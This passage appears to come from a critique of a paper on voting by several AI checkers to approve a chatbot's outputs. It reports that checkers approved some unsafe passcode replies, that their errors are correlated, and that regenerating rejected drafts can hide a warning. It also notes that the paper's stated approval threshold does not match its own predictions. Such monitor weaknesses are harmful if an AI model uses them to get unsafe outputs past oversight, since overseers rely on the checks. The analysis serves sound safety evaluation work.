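| Observed in 1,000 approved outputs | 15.6% | 3.2% |

The simple assumption held up on the maths problem but failed on the passcode task, by more than the table suggests. The chatbot wrote 168 unsafe replies during the experiment, and the checkers approved 32 of them, or 19%. In the earlier sample, a single checker had approved an unsafe reply 18.4% of the time. If that chance were the same for every unsafe reply, only about 8% would have got at least three approvals out of six, and about 1% at least four. The overall failure rate stayed fairly low partly because a smaller share of the chatbot's replies were unsafe than in the earlier sample (15% instead of 22%). The paper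 gives the required number of approvals as four, but its predictions match its formulas only if three were enough.

The cost of reducing failures also depends on whether all bad outputs are equally convincing. On the maths problem, each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds 3.84 times the cost of one unchecked answer if they are, and 9.91 times if some are more convincing than others. Watts and Sokol extrapolate to failure rates of one in a trillion from 100 sampled outputs for one task and 50 for the other. Samples that small are unlikely to include a rare error that nearly every checker would approve.

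The paper's proof that failures keep falling assumes that the output with the highest approval rate is safe, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can fully guarantee this. Suppose that out of every 100 drafts of press procedures, 97 are sound, 2 have errors that checkers usually notice, and 1 omits the ram block because the drawing omits it. If the checkers use the same drawing, they may approve that draft as readily as a sound one. In that case, extra votes can remove the 2 drafts with noticeable errors, but about 1% of the approved drafts will still omit the ram block, however many checkers vote.

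Repeated votes from one model may add little information. When *CARE* had the same model rate each sentence five times, all five ratings agreed in 63% to 90% of cases. *CARE* notes that this agreement measures consistency and doesn't prove that the ratings are right.

Regenerating rejected drafts can also hide a warning. If the checkers reject five drafts for one press and approve the sixth, the sixth may be sound, or it may contain an error they can't detect. The site should keep the rejected drafts, record the number of attempts, and review the approved draft more fully if it took several attempts.
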